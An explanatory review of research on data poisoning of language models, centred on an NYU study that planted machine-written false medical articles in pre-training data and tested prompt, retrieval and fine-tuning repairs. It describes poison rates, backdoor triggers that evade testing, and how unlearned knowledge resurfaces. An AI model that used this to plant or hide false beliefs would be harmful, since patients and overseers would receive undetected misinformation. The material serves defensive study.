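# Whether prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning remove false or harmful knowledge that language models learned from poisoned data

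## What it means to remove something a model has learned

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts a very large collection of text well. Much of that collection comes from the web, and nobody has checked most of it. Some of it is wrong by accident, and some may be there because a person wanted future models to repeat it. Researchers call training text poisoned data when someone has deliberately added false or harmful content to it. They sometimes add such content themselves for an experiment, as a group at New York University did with medical text.

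A developer who finds that a finished model repeats a false claim about a medicine can instruct the model to be careful, supply reliable documents with each question, or train the model further. She can also start again with cleaner data, which costs far more. A model can stop giving a bad answer and still retain everything it needs to give it again, so before judging the cheaper repairs she needs to decide whether they must remove that knowledge or only stop the answer.

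### From repeated text to answers

During training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection, which does not measure whether the text is true. When the model answers a question, it also predicts next tokens, producing a likely continuation of the question.

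In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars, into the training data of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model. The model learned from these passages even though they were fictional. Each time it trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the passage's key phrases jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. These gains accumulated over ten presentations spaced 100 training steps apart. When the researchers used paraphrases instead of exact copies, the model improved almost as much on reworded sentences as on the original wording. Exact copies produced a larger gain that faded faster. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a strong correlation (0.93) between the logarithm of a fact's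 frequency in OLMo's training text and the model's chance of recalling it.

A model trained on both true and false versions of a claim may not favor the true one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the right answer 50% of the probability. The model with 86 million weights gave it 59.0% when the errors were random, but 48.8% when the errors all followed one consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the false answers being shorter. These are tiny models on a narrow subject, and with one other consistent rule, the right answers were slightly favored. Still, a planted medical claim looks much more like a consistent rule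 than like random errors. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of test questions, calls such results "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that the training objective itself rewards.

Larger models that already know the right answer can lose it too. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 well-established facts and varied the share of false statements. They measured the preference for the truth as log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question). With 10% false statements, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time; with 50%, 27 to 33%; and with 90% or more, over 55%. The share of unclear answers barely changed, so the models mostly switched directly from the true answer to the false one. The shares of false statements cover only text about the chosen facts. The poison rate, the share of all training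 tokens that are poisoned, is usually far smaller, for example 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

### The training stages

The training just described is pre-training, the first and longest stage. It produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter round of the same next-token training on selected material, such as science and reasoning texts.

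Everything after that is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example questions with good answers. In preference training, they use pairs of answers to the same question and raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a set of questions, and a scoring rule rewards some of them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a version in which a program checks the answers. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) had a second language model score each answer one or zero.

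The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a fully open model family trained in all of them, in this order, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the amounts as 5.93 trillion tokens for pre-training, 150 billion for the middle stages and 45 billion for post-training, which is less than a hundredth of the pre-training total. For an Arabic–English model, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports about 2.94 million question-and-answer examples for SFT and 195,000 preference pairs.

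Developers can inspect a few million post-training examples, at least in part. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies often check their post-training data by hand, whereas pre-training datasets are too big to verify. Post-training also doesn't revisit the pre-training text. If no post-training example mentions a particular drug, nothing in post-training directly corrects a false claim about it, and any improvement has to come from examples about something else.

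### What each repair changes

| Repair | Input | Weights | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | changes | same | no direct effect |
| Retrieved documents | changes | same | no direct effect |
| SFT, preference training, reinforcement learning | same | change | no direct effect |
| Unlearning | same | changes | no direct effect |
| Output check | same | same | blocks or flags it |

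In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it approximates one trained without certain data. An output check is a separate program that examines the model's finished answer.

Suppression means that the model gives the harmful answer less often but can still produce it under other conditions. Removal means that the model behaves, under every test applied, like one that never saw the poisoned data. Based on the table, prompting and retrieval can suppress a false claim but cannot remove it, because they leave the model's weights unchanged. Without the added instruction or document, the model assigns the same probabilities to its answers as it did before.

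Knowledge that contradicts an instruction can remain active even while the instruction is in place. The evidence comes from experiments on the reverse case, in which a prompt contradicted something true that the model had learned. Sutradhar and Roger found that an ordinary Qwen3 model often went along with a false fact in its prompt, but almost always named the prompt as its source. When they decoded the model's internal activity into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often than when the prompt contained no false fact. A true document in the prompt probably leaves a learned falsehood in place in the same way, though that is an inference from their result.

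Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could remove a claim, but it often doesn't. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact, and that a few steps of further training bring those abilities back. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise interprets later work as showing that current methods mostly make shallow edits.

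*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a method removes a fact only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the fact been different. Its example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Formally, the weights after unlearning, U(θ), must share no information with the right answer, Y, so that I(U(θ); Y) = 0. Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, so researchers test the model's behaviour instead, and a claim of removal is only as strong as those tests.

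Suppression may be good enough for some purposes, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. A patient who reads a correct answer has no reason to care what the weights contain. But the suppressed knowledge can resurface when the protective prompt is missing, the search system finds nothing useful, or another company fine-tunes the model for its own product.

### A false fact, a backdoor and a bad habit

Suppose a fictional painkiller, Orvantel, is dangerous when taken with alcohol, and poisoned text contains the false claim that the combination is safe. A model could learn three different things from this text.

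The model could learn a plain false fact, such as that it is fine to drink wine with Orvantel. It would then repeat the error to any user who asks about the combination, and in a patient leaflet that it drafts. Zhang and colleagues stress that a planted belief can affect everyone who asks about the topic.

A model could learn a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. It would answer an ordinary question about Orvantel with the proper warning and give the false reassurance only when the trigger is present. Testers who don't know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the trigger made models produce gibberish, but without it their output was indistinguishable, by the measure used, from that of unpoisoned models.

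Or the model could learn a general tendency to give bad advice. It would then be careless about Orvantel, insulin, chest pain and perhaps matters outside medicine. Sutradhar and Roger mention the wider pattern, in which training on a narrow subject changes behaviour on subjects far from it. A document that corrects the Orvantel claim would do little to improve the model's answers about insulin, because the problem is no longer limited to one false statement.

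### Tests for a repair, and what they miss

The obvious test of whether a model has lost harmful knowledge is to question it directly many times and have reviewers judge the answers. The share they find medically harmful, called the harmful-response rate, measures how often ordinary users will get such answers, but it is a poor guide to what the model retains. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined a Llama 2 model that its makers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The makers had measured the model's familiarity with the books by scoring how it continued related passages. Its familiarity was 77% lower than the original model's on this measure, but it did better than the original on short-answer trivia about the books.

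Testers can reword the question, change its format or translate it to catch repairs that hold only for the trained wording. The format can affect the result. In an ice-hockey example from Churina and colleagues, the poisoned model replaced "puck" with "ball" in direct and true/false questions, but in stricter formats it often gave malformed output. Testers can try only a limited number of paraphrases, though, and these are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. Rewording may also fail to bring out some retained knowledge. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), researchers recovered supposedly forgotten information by adding a computed pattern to the model's internal activity as it answered.

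A harder test is to give the model a task that depends on the fact without mentioning it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted the false fact that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the correct temperature is 350 °F, and then asked for smart-oven code, kitchen safety rules and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. For Orvantel, the task could be to write a discharge leaflet. Such tasks show whether a claim has spread into the model's reasoning, but not whether a change is in the weights or only in the prompt. Models given the false fact only in a prompt also used it in these tasks at high rates, though they often dropped it when challenged. Likewise, a model given a retrieved correction could write a faultless leaflet even if its weights were unrepaired. The results are also somewhat uncertain because Slocum and colleagues used another language model as judge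 and skipped answers it found ambiguous.

These scores need to be compared with those of a clean control, a model trained in the same way but without the poisoned data, because an unpoisoned model also makes medical mistakes. A control is expensive because it can require a second pre-training run, and a model whose outputs match the control's can still retain what it was meant to lose. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean and a control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control until their outputs were practically the same in both languages. When both models were given up to 500 steps of training on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the control. A fresh network trained on the same outputs learned Korean at about the control's pace. This indicates that the imitator's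 weights still held its old ability, which comparing outputs had not revealed.

That last step, a relearning test, briefly retrains the model on related material to see whether the lost knowledge comes back quickly. Speed is hard to interpret without a control, and retraining on the fact itself may simply teach it again. To avoid these problems, Deeb and Roger made the model unlearn a set of independent facts, then retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. For every method they tried on knowledge from pre-training, accuracy on the 157 facts returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining, which shows that most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

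However, the outcome depends on the retraining text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on sentences structured like the forgotten ones sometimes restored them when retraining on sentences about the same topic did not, so a tester who used only topical text would have judged the unlearning successful. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that forgotten knowledge returned even after unrelated fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger say their own test could miss facts if each were hidden in a different part of the network.

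They also found that it matters when the model learned the knowledge. When they taught a model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. This result comes from a single dataset, but it is a reason to be cautious about experiments that plant a falsehood late in training and then report that it was easy to remove.

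## The New York University experiment with false medical text

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, put false medical articles into the pre-training data rather than adding them later, when the falsehoods might be easier to remove. People then judged what the finished models wrote about medicine. The researchers also tried three inexpensive repairs on the poisoned models: a sentence of instruction, retrieved PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning on medical questions and answers. None produced a statistically significant fall in harmful answers. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that such attempts "proved ineffective", but the lack of a significant fall doesn't show that the repairs had no effect. This difference matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for retraining.

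### What the models read

The group used The Pile, a popular public text collection that combines 22 sources, from PubMed abstracts and court opinions to film subtitles and raw web pages. In the supplement, they sort these sources by whether a stranger could get false text into each one if somebody collected it again today. They call seven vulnerable because contributions don't go through peer review or a comparable check. These include Common Crawl (a huge scrape of the open web), GitHub, StackExchange and YouTube subtitles. They call the other fifteen stable, though some of these classifications are debatable. Wikipedia is on the stable list because its editors police one another, but the group concedes that vandalism of obscure articles may go unnoticed. Books3, which came from a file-sharing tracker, is there because members voted on uploads. Stable also doesn't mean correct. Project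 Gutenberg's old books qualify because nobody can tamper with them any more, even though their medical advice may be wrong.

The researchers chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, these topics come up more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. Most mentions are in PubMed papers and abstracts, but a significant share come from Common Crawl. A false web page about strokes therefore competes with a lot of reviewed text, while one about a specific medication has less competition because medication names were among the rarest terms. If frequency helps recall, as it did in OLMo, a model's correct knowledge of rarely discussed drugs should be the most vulnerable to false text.

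The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to write 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre, mentions one example, a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The researchers attacked some topics and kept others as controls.

The training program drew some of its text directly from the false articles instead of from The Pile, and the researchers didn't post the articles on the web. Each training step covered 512 stretches of 2,048 tokens, or 1,048,576 tokens. At a poison rate of 0.5%, about 5,242 of those tokens came from false articles, and at 1% about 10,484. These percentages are shares of all training tokens, although TechSpot describes them as shares of the text on the attacked topic. Because this method bypasses filters, duplicate removal and anything else that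 might keep a false page out of a real dataset, the results only describe what happens once false text has got in.

The smaller models had 1.3 billion weights and trained for 30,000 steps, or 31.4 billion tokens. One was a clean control and six were poisoned, which fits three medical fields at two poison rates each. The larger models had 4 billion weights and trained for 100,000 steps, or 104.7 billion tokens. Both sizes were trained on about 25 tokens per weight, a little more than the 20 recommended by a common rule of thumb. This is very little training by current standards. Olmo 3's pre-training used more than fifty times as many tokens as the larger models here. The group trained its own small models from scratch, so NYU Langone's account is wrong that the misinformation went into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2".

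At a poison rate of 0.5%, a smaller model trained on about 157 million poisoned tokens. All 50,000 articles contain only about 30 million, so the model must have trained on each one five times on average, or more if the researchers used only part of the set. At 1%, the average is ten times. Chang and colleagues found that gains from repeated passages accumulate, so it would be odd if this much repetition had no effect. At 0.001%, though, a larger model trained on only about a million poisoned tokens, equal to some 1,750 articles of average length. This works out to one article every 57 training steps, with about 60 million tokens of ordinary text in between.

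### How people judged harm

The researchers had each model continue the opening of a sentence. For the three main fields they used five openings, each a medical term followed by a word such as "symptoms", "risks" or "treatment". Separate experiments on vaccines used ten. They picked a random synonym of the term each time so that results wouldn't depend on one name for a disease. Every continuation was at least 30 tokens long. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.7. This replaces each token's probability p with one proportional to p^(1/0.7), which shifts some probability from rare tokens to likely ones.

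Reviewers then read hundreds of these passages and marked the harmful ones. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, describe this as blinded clinical review, meaning that the reviewers did not know which model had produced each passage. Blinding matters because harmfulness is partly a matter of opinion, and reviewers who expect a poisoned model to be dangerous are more likely to mark its passages as harmful.

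Human readers can catch false claims that automatic matching misses. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on misleading Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed more than 180 arrests for arson, when in fact 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds. The trained models claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training, but only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. A program searching for that number would have missed the other eight, which a person reading for meaning would have caught.

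The openings were ordinary text, much like what a worried patient might type into a search box, with no trigger and no attempt to trick the model. They were quite unlike questions to a chatbot, because these were base models, which can only continue the text they are given. Small base models write dangerous nonsense even when their training data has not been poisoned, so the relevant measure is how much the poisoned models differ from the clean control.

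### Harm at each poison rate

The models poisoned at 0.5% and 1% were more likely than the clean one to produce misinformation on the attacked topics. TechSpot reports that they also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers had left alone. This second finding looks more like a general tendency to give bad advice than a set of separate false facts, so using documents to correct facts one by one may not repair it.

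The researchers then lowered the rate to see where the effect stopped. At 0.01%, more than 10% of answers were wrong, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a weak source for the number because it reposts a news report. At 0.001%, more than 7% were still wrong. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report a 4.8% rise in harmful completions in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, and Tangermann quotes the same figure in *Poison the AI Well* for a million poisoned tokens out of 100 billion.

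The 4.8% increase is almost certainly in percentage points. If it were relative, the clean model's rate would have been about 6.7% against the poisoned model's 7%, and the reviewers would have needed tens of thousands of answers to detect the difference, but they read only hundreds. Assuming both figures come from the same comparison, an increase of 4.8 percentage points means the harmful-response rate rose from roughly 2% to roughly 7%. That is still a small share of answers, but about three times the clean model's rate.

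Carew, a physician who summarised the study for the site JournalFeed, gives the rise as about 5%, with P = 0.03836. If the two models were equally harmful, chance would produce a result at least this extreme about four times in a hundred. That is modest evidence for a single comparison. The researchers also tested several poison rates and singled out the lowest one that gave a significant result, which tends to favour results that reached significance by chance.

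The P value probably also leaves out chance differences between training runs. Two clean models that start from different random numbers will not give identical answers, and one may be slightly worse on medicine by chance. To account for this, Tian and Rizoiu trained a second clean model and measured how often the two clean ones disagreed. Alber and colleagues had a single clean control among their smaller models. A test that counts answers treats each one as separate evidence, but chance differences in a model's training can affect all of its answers.

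The result at 0.001% could still be correct. It is consistent with the results at poisoning rates up to a thousand times higher, and it would be surprising if the effect vanished at some sharp threshold. But the evidence that heavy poisoning raises harm is much stronger than the evidence that one token in 100,000 is enough. Carew adds that the study relied on a single training dataset.

### Why the benchmarks looked normal

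Alber and colleagues also gave their models the standard tests, or benchmarks, that developers use to compare medical language models. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical tests: MedQA (1,273 questions from medical licensing exams), MedMCQA (4,183 from Indian entrance exams), PubMedQA (500 research questions to answer with yes, no or maybe) and two medical parts of a general test called MMLU (272 and 265 questions). Two other tests, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, measured general language ability. Because models tend to prefer an option for its position in the list, the researchers put the options in every possible order, averaged each option's probability, and took the option with the highest average as the answer.

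Such tests would miss the damage for several reasons. An exam that covers all of medicine contains few questions on any one topic. If one question in a hundred concerned a poisoned topic and the model got them all wrong, its score would fall by at most one percentage point. On a test of 272 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of almost three points, so nobody could detect that fall. A small base model may also have been close to guessing on the harder exams, in which case it had little knowledge to lose. Picking an option from a list is also a different task from writing a paragraph about a drug.

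Tian and Rizoiu found the same thing on a larger scale and with a better model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on false statements about capital cities and tested it on 14,042 MMLU questions. Its accuracy fell by 4.39 points, but it scored only 0.31 points below a matched model trained on true statements, a difference well within chance. Nearly all the loss therefore came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods.

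*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark performance cannot be the main safety signal for a medical model. This also applies to repairs. If a developer fine-tunes a suspect model and its exam scores are still normal, that doesn't show whether the poison is gone, because the scores were normal before the fine-tuning.

### One sentence of instruction

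The simplest repair was to add a sentence before every opening. It told the model to keep to evidence-based medicine and to make sure its responses "are not harmful or dangerous". The researchers tried this alone on the 4-billion-weight model with a poison rate of 0.001% and did not find a significant reduction in harmful answers.

It would have been surprising if the prompts had worked. A base model processes the added sentence as more text to continue, so the sentence helps only to the extent that similar sentences in The Pile came before more careful writing, which they may have done slightly. But the false articles imitated respectable medical writing, so mentioning evidence-based medicine would not clearly steer the model away from them.

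A chatbot instructed to avoid harm might give a cautious answer about drinking wine with Orvantel, the fictional painkiller that is dangerous with alcohol, because its post-training contained many examples of caution. A base model given the same instruction, followed by the words "Orvantel risks", has had no such training. The experiment is a fair test of whether an instruction helps a base model, but hardly anyone uses a base model to give medical advice.

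### Nine abstracts out of 23 million

For retrieval, the researchers used MedCPT, a small model that learned from PubMed's search logs which articles people click on after which searches. They used it to turn each of 23,474,386 PubMed abstracts into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and did the same with each sentence opening. They then looked for the abstract whose embedding pointed in the direction most similar to the opening's, which is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the two. They compared every opening with every abstract, which is slow but cannot miss the closest match. Then they placed that abstract before the opening and let the same 0.001% model continue.

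They again saw no significant fall. The search worked as designed, so any problem lay in the text it retrieved and how the model used that text.

The search returned only nine different abstracts. The paper gives the number of prompts as 30 but says in the same sentence that the nine abstracts served "the 20 completions", and it doesn't explain the difference. With either number, several prompts shared an abstract, as one would expect when prompts differ by only a word. Searches for the "risks", "dangers" and "side effects" of the same vaccine return much the same results. The experiment therefore in effect tested nine documents from a library of 23 million. If two or three of them were useless, a large part of the sample had no chance of improving.

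The closest abstract also may not address the false claim. A search for "Orvantel risks" might return a sound paper on how the liver breaks Orvantel down that never mentions alcohol. Alber and colleagues do not report how many of the nine abstracts contradicted anything in the false articles, so a failure to improve could mean that the model ignored good evidence or that it never received any.

The Pile also contains PubMed abstracts, so the model had already trained on this kind of text. An abstract placed directly before the opening should still influence the next words more than one seen somewhere in 100 billion tokens of training data. But a base model has not been trained to treat a document as a source to answer from, so it may continue in the style of an abstract while stating whichever facts are most probable. The researchers acknowledge that their models had no training in following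 instructions or making the best use of retrieved context, and that results may differ for models that have. This is a major limitation for retrieval in particular, since practical systems almost always pair it with an instruction-following model.

### Fine-tuning on medical questions

The third repair changed the weights. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on MedQuAD, a set of 16,407 medical questions and answers on a wide range of topics. They went through the set ten times in batches of 64, or about 2,560 training steps. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was 0.00003, a quarter of the pre-training rate.

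Even if every question and answer in MedQuAD had filled the model's window of 2,048 tokens, ten passes would amount to about 336 million tokens, or 0.3% of the pre-training total. The real figure is surely lower. A small amount of fine-tuning can still change how a model writes a good deal. The paper doesn't report whether MedQuAD covers the poisoned topics, so any improvement may have depended on a general shift towards sound medical writing.

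The test may have missed such a shift. The researchers fine-tuned the model on questions and answers, then prompted it with the same bare sentence openings as before. A model can learn to answer questions soberly and still complete "Orvantel risks" as it learned to from web pages, because the fine-tuning included nothing like that prompt. This would fit the "thin wrapper" account of fine-tuning, in which new behaviour is added while old abilities remain intact. It would also mean that the researchers tested the model with the kind of prompt least likely to show the effect of fine-tuning. Asking the fine-tuned model real questions would have shown whether its answers had changed, with little extra work.

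It is also unclear which model was fine-tuned. According to the supplement's opening paragraph on repairs, "each method" was applied to the model with a poison rate of 0.001%, but the paragraph on fine-tuning describes a model "trained using 0.1% harmful data". Both figures may be correct, because the opening paragraph names only prompting and retrieval, and "each method" may refer just to those. Otherwise one of the figures is a mistake. If 0.1% is right, the fine-tuned model was trained on about 105 million tokens of poison, a hundred times as much as the model in the other two tests. Its result then cannot be ranked against the others, and the only sensible comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning.

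The researchers did not test preference training or reinforcement learning. They cite other studies in which such methods failed to eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. That is a different problem, because a method that fails to stop a model from inventing things could still reduce how often it repeats a particular planted claim.

### What a missing reduction can show

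Alber and colleagues call these analyses "rudimentary" and say only that they "did not observe significantly reduced frequency of harmful content generation". Concluding that the repairs don't work would also require showing that the test could have detected a repair that did.

For each repair, they compared the share of harmful answers before and after with a one-tailed z-test. If p₁ is the share from the poisoned model, p₂ the share after the repair, p the share in both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of answers, then

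z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

At the usual 5% level, the fall counts as significant if z is above 1.645. With few answers, the denominator of z is large, so even a big improvement can leave z below that threshold. The test's power is the chance that a real improvement of a given size will put z above the threshold. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power.

Suppose a repair cuts the harmful-response rate from 30% to 20%, which any hospital would be glad to have. The number of answers needed in each group for 80% power is roughly

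n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 230

With 120 answers per group, the test would miss this improvement almost half the time, and with 20 per group, about four times in five.

The supplement doesn't give the number of answers for each repair. It mentions only the "hundreds of passages" that people reviewed across the whole study and 20 completions in its description of retrieval. Those 20 may not be the full sample, since a model can continue the same opening many times. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the number of answers in the main comparison at 0.001%. If the harmful-response rate rose from 2.2% to 7%, and P = 0.03836 came from the same kind of one-tailed test, there were about 120 answers per group. If instead around 30% of answers in both models were harmful, the same rise and P value would imply about 540 per group.

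The sample size matters little for the main objection. A one-tailed P of 0.03836 corresponds to z = 1.77, so the test only just detected the harm the poison caused. A perfect repair would return the poisoned model exactly to the clean model's rate. With the same number of answers, the difference to detect would be the same, so z should again be around 1.77, with random variation. It would exceed 1.645, the one-tailed 5% threshold, only about 55% of the time (about 66% if the published P value was two-tailed). A repair that removed half of the added harm would reach significance about one time in five.

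So a flawless repair could easily have produced the result that Alber and colleagues report. These percentages are probably generous, because they assume that the true rise was as large as the measured one. The measured rise is likely to be an overestimate, because the researchers chose the least poisoned model that showed a significant effect. Their choice was understandable, since it shows that even tiny doses are a concern, but it was a poor one for testing repairs because it left the least harm to remove. A repair's effect would have been easier to detect in the models at 0.5% or 1%.

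By the same reasoning, the fine-tuning result may be the most informative of the three if that model really had a poison rate of 0.1%, because more poison should add more harm and make an improvement easier to detect. But the doubts about the prompts remain, and a mismatch between training and testing matters most for fine-tuning.

A stronger version of the experiment would state in advance the smallest improvement that matters, and collect enough answers to rule out an improvement of that size or larger. Human reviewers would need to read almost 1,200 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a repair that cut the rate from 7% to 4.6%, halving the added harm.

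The test was also one-sided, since it checked only for a fall in harmful answers relative to the poisoned model. It could not distinguish a repair that did nothing from one that made matters worse, and a success would not have meant that the model was as safe as the clean control. It also could not have shown that the false knowledge was removed. With an instruction or a retrieved abstract, even a large fall in harmful answers would have been suppression. Fine-tuning might in principle have removed something, but to find out, the researchers would have had to compare the repaired model with the clean one, vary the prompts and run a relearning test. They measured how often the models wrote harmful text, which is the right measure if the question is what patients will read. Their own proposal, checking outputs against a database of medical relationships, leaves the model unchanged.

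### Later evidence from other models

Two later studies are relevant to these gaps, though neither repeats the experiment. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examined unsupported medical claims already in ordinary training data and tested general instruction-tuned models, including versions of OLMo and LLaMA 3. When researchers asked these models directly what evidence there was for such a claim, 85% of responses denied it and 10% supported it. When the question assumed the claim was true, only 54% denied it and 31% supported it. The models seemed more likely to repeat a claim when a larger share of training documents supported it, and this share predicted their answers better than the number of supporting documents did.

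Instruction-tuned models rejected most of the false claims, which is a reason to think that results from Alber and colleagues' base models overstate how vulnerable a finished chatbot would be. Yet the composition of the training data still seemed to affect the models' answers after instruction tuning, and a small change in the question tripled the rate of bad answers. The study is observational, and nobody removed the supporting documents to see what would happen. Claims with many supporting documents may differ in other ways from claims with few, for instance by being more plausible.

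Tian and Rizoiu address the fine-tuning question more directly, because they separated the effect of more training in general from the effect of training on the correct version of the false fact, which MedQuAD may have mixed. They taught Qwen models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then continued training for 2,048 steps on text that left out the affected countries. The models began their answer with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts before this further training and on 146 after it. Training on the true capitals, however, suppressed the false answers.

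That success did not always extend to a guessing game that Tian and Rizoiu also used to test the models. In the game, a fixed program had to pick a country's capital from eight city cards using only the model's true-or-false answers about groups of four. In one version of the experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones during the first round of training. After correction, these models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but in the game their answers led the program to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking at random. Clean models with the same correction training managed 88.4%. The corrected models' answers to the game's questions seem to have become close to random rather than reverting to the old falsehood, since most of the wrong picks were not the false capital.

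When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as they would on the web and did in The Pile, the damage was much milder, and the corrected models reached 82.7% in the game. These models had also finished pre-training before they were trained on the falsehoods, and the correction results come from three runs with a single model family. The results therefore can't be applied directly to a model trained on false medical text from the start, but they suggest a possible explanation for the MedQuAD result. Training on sixteen thousand sound answers on diverse topics may be more like the training that left the false answer "Berlin" in place than the training that restored "Paris".

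## Checking answers against a medical knowledge graph

After finding no repair that clearly worked, Alber and colleagues proposed leaving the poisoned models unchanged and checking their output. A separate program compares each passage with a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts joined by named relations, and flags passages containing statements that the graph doesn't support. This suppresses the false knowledge without removing it from the model. But the checker doesn't require knowing which topics an attacker chose. Because it examines every answer, it can also catch a false answer set off by a trigger that testers never found.

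### From sentences to triplets

GPT-4 first rewrites the passage's medical statements as triplets, each with an origin, a relation and a target. The researchers instructed it to leave out vague terms such as "a medication" and to prefer a few certain triplets to many uncertain ones. Dangerous advice that is vaguely worded may therefore never be compared with the graph.

The graph comes from the Biomedical Informatics Ontology System (BIOS), which its makers compiled by algorithm from PubMed abstracts and papers. Alber and colleagues removed the synonyms from its millions of concepts, which left 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. They used MedCPT, the embedding model from their retrieval experiment, to match each term in a passage to the closest concept in the graph, such as "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". If a term has an exact match, the program discards the looser ones.

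Suppose a model writes that aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain). This is false and dangerous, because aspirin hinders clotting. GPT-4 extracts (aspirin, treats, haemorrhagic stroke), and the program matches it to the candidate (aspirin, may treat, haemorrhagic stroke). The graph doesn't contain this triplet, so the program labels the statement false and flags the passage.

Now suppose the model correctly writes that aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke, an example from Alber and colleagues. The embeddings for "treats" and "does not treat" are so similar that the program arrives at the same candidate, finds it missing and would again return "false". To prevent this, the program uses spaCy, a language-processing tool, to look for a negation in the relation. If there is one, the program reverses the verdict, and the statement passes.

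Because of this reversal, gaps in the graph can cause missed errors as well as false alarms. If the graph lacks the link between a disease and a drug that treats it, the program flags a passage recommending the drug and accepts one that says the drug is useless.

The researchers also had GPT-4 judge each triplet in place of the graph. It answered "true" or "false" from its training, and they told it to answer "false" when its training didn't settle the matter. Both versions use GPT-4 to extract the triplets and treat any they can't confirm as false. The graph's advantage is that a person can trace each verdict to an entry, or to the lack of one. GPT-4 may also have learned from poisoned text. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to language models as judges in general in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*.

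NYU Langone describes the graph method as near-real-time and easy to run on consumer-grade hardware. That description fits the matching step, since MedCPT has only 110 million weights, but in the experiments the extraction step ran on OpenAI's servers.

### How many harmless passages the checker flags

The checker flagged 91.9% of the harmful passages (recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (precision). F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 85.7%. The checker classified 78.1% of all passages correctly.

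None of these figures directly gives the share of harmless passages that the checker flagged. But if all four come from the same test set, they determine it. Let h be the share of test passages that were harmful. Then, as shares of all passages:

- harmful and flagged: 0.919h
- harmful and missed: 0.081h
- all flagged: 0.919h / 0.803 = 1.144h
- harmless but flagged: 1.144h − 0.919h = 0.225h

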